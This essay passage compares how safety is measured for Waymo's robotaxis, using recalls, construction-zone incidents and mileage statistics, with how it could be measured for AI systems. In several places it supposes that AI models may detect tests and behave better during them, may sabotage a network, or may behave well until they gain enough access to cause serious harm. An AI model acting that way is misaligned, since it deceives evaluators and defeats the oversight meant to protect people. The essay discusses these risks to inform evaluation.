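Waymo had already stopped its freeway rides once that year, after similar incidents in May, and made changes. In June, it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo had also issued a recall in December 2025, after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

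Few sober drivers would follow two other cars into a closed construction site, and fewer still would try to get past a line of police cars. As with language models, a low error rate doesn't mean the errors are the ones people expect. The fact that three cars entered the same closure also suggests a flaw in their shared software. A recall can correct such a flaw in every car at once, but in this case the first attempt didn't work.

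The good average and the freeway ban are compatible. A car that drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone adds nothing to the injury figures. Even if it did hit people, the average might hardly change.

Suppose one mile in 1,000 passes through a construction zone, and a self-driving car has 500 injury crashes per million miles there and 0.67 everywhere else. Its overall rate would be about 1.17 per million miles, still 69% below the 3.77 that Waymo gives for human drivers. But its rate in construction zones would be more than 130 times that human average. Road workers would bear most of the risk there, and they would be right to object however good the overall figure was.

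California therefore gave more weight to predictability than to average safety. The state will lift the ban when Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. More safe miles on city streets wouldn't meet that condition.

### What cars and AI systems don't share

The comparison works best for AI systems that do one limited job many times. A hospital that uses AI to read X-rays can compare how many fractures the system misses with how many its doctors miss, without needing to know whether the system has aims.

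General-purpose agents are harder to assess this way, partly because their abilities are less limited. A self-driving car can hit only what is near it, and it can't obtain a password or do a chemist's work. A fleet could do more damage, because a faulty update or a hack could affect thousands of cars at once. But engineers still know roughly what a car can do, while AI developers sometimes discover their models' abilities after release.

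Cars also cause many small harms for each large one. In the 2013 figures, there were about 70 reported injuries for every death, which makes it possible to learn about deaths indirectly. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, responded to Kalra and Paddock by suggesting that testers count crashes instead, which would take only about a million miles. He pointed out that driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags, which stop many crashes from becoming fatal.

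No such ratio is known for AI. If the hospital's agent mixes up dates once a week, that is very weak evidence about how likely it is to sabotage the network, because the two failures may have different causes. Counting small errors still helps estimate the harm from larger honest mistakes of the same kind.

Developers cannot measure the risk of the rarest disasters by counting how often they happen. To show with 95% confidence that an AI system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, a developer would need about 30,000 years of use without one. Running 30,000 copies for a year would be enough only if they failed independently, but copies of one model share the same flaws.

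Self-driving cars also don't detect tests and behave better during them, as some AI models may. One well-known exception among ordinary cars is Volkswagen's diesels, which had software that recognised the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found this by measuring emissions during real driving, when the software couldn't detect that the cars were being tested. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately gave the cars the ability to recognise a test, but a language model can acquire that ability without anyone intending it.

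### Building a record for AI

Supporters of the comparison can reply that cars didn't begin with a record either. Developers could release AI agents in stages and report what goes wrong, so that evidence accumulates while the possible damage is still small. Kalra and Paddock recommended something similar for cars, with pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

California already approves autonomous cars in stages. A company must test its cars with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for full deployment. For light vehicles, each stage of testing requires 50,000 miles. Testing over that distance can catch only very bad cars. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. A car with the same rate has a 91% chance of finishing a stage without a reported crash, and a car that crashes ten times as often still has a 39% chance.

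The state therefore also requires a safety case, and the mileage adds to whatever confidence the safety case justifies. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that this approach is more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumes nobody knew anything about the car before the test. But it adds that the result depends heavily on how confident people were to begin with.

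Suppose a new car is either one-tenth as deadly as human drivers or three times as deadly, and it drives 100 million miles without a death. An engineer who was 90% sure that it was the safer kind should now think there is a 0.5% chance that it is the dangerous kind. An engineer who started at 50% should still think there is a 4% chance. With AI, people's initial estimates differ much more, so the same clean record will leave them disagreeing more than the two engineers do.

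Incident reports are useful only if people also know how much the system was used. Since 2021, American companies have had to report crashes involving self-driving cars, but not the cars' mileage. The IIHS researchers began with 1,692 reports, which described 977 separate incidents. They concluded that reviewing each report by hand won't be practical as fleets grow. A reporting system for AI would need to record the number of tasks as well as the failures, and it would need a common definition of an incident before the reports became too numerous to sort.

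It should also include near misses. California restricted Waymo before anyone was hurt on a freeway, and the AI break-ins of 2026 gave developers a similar chance to act before something worse happened. Counting near misses is probably the most useful lesson from cars, because nobody has to wait for a catastrophe to have something to count.

Staged release is less helpful against an agent that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious harm. People would see its clean record at each early stage as a reason to move it to the next. An agent with no such strategy can still fail in new ways at a new stage. Waymo's cars had driven themselves on freeways for years before the company offered passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. The company had to stop those trips for the first time six months later.
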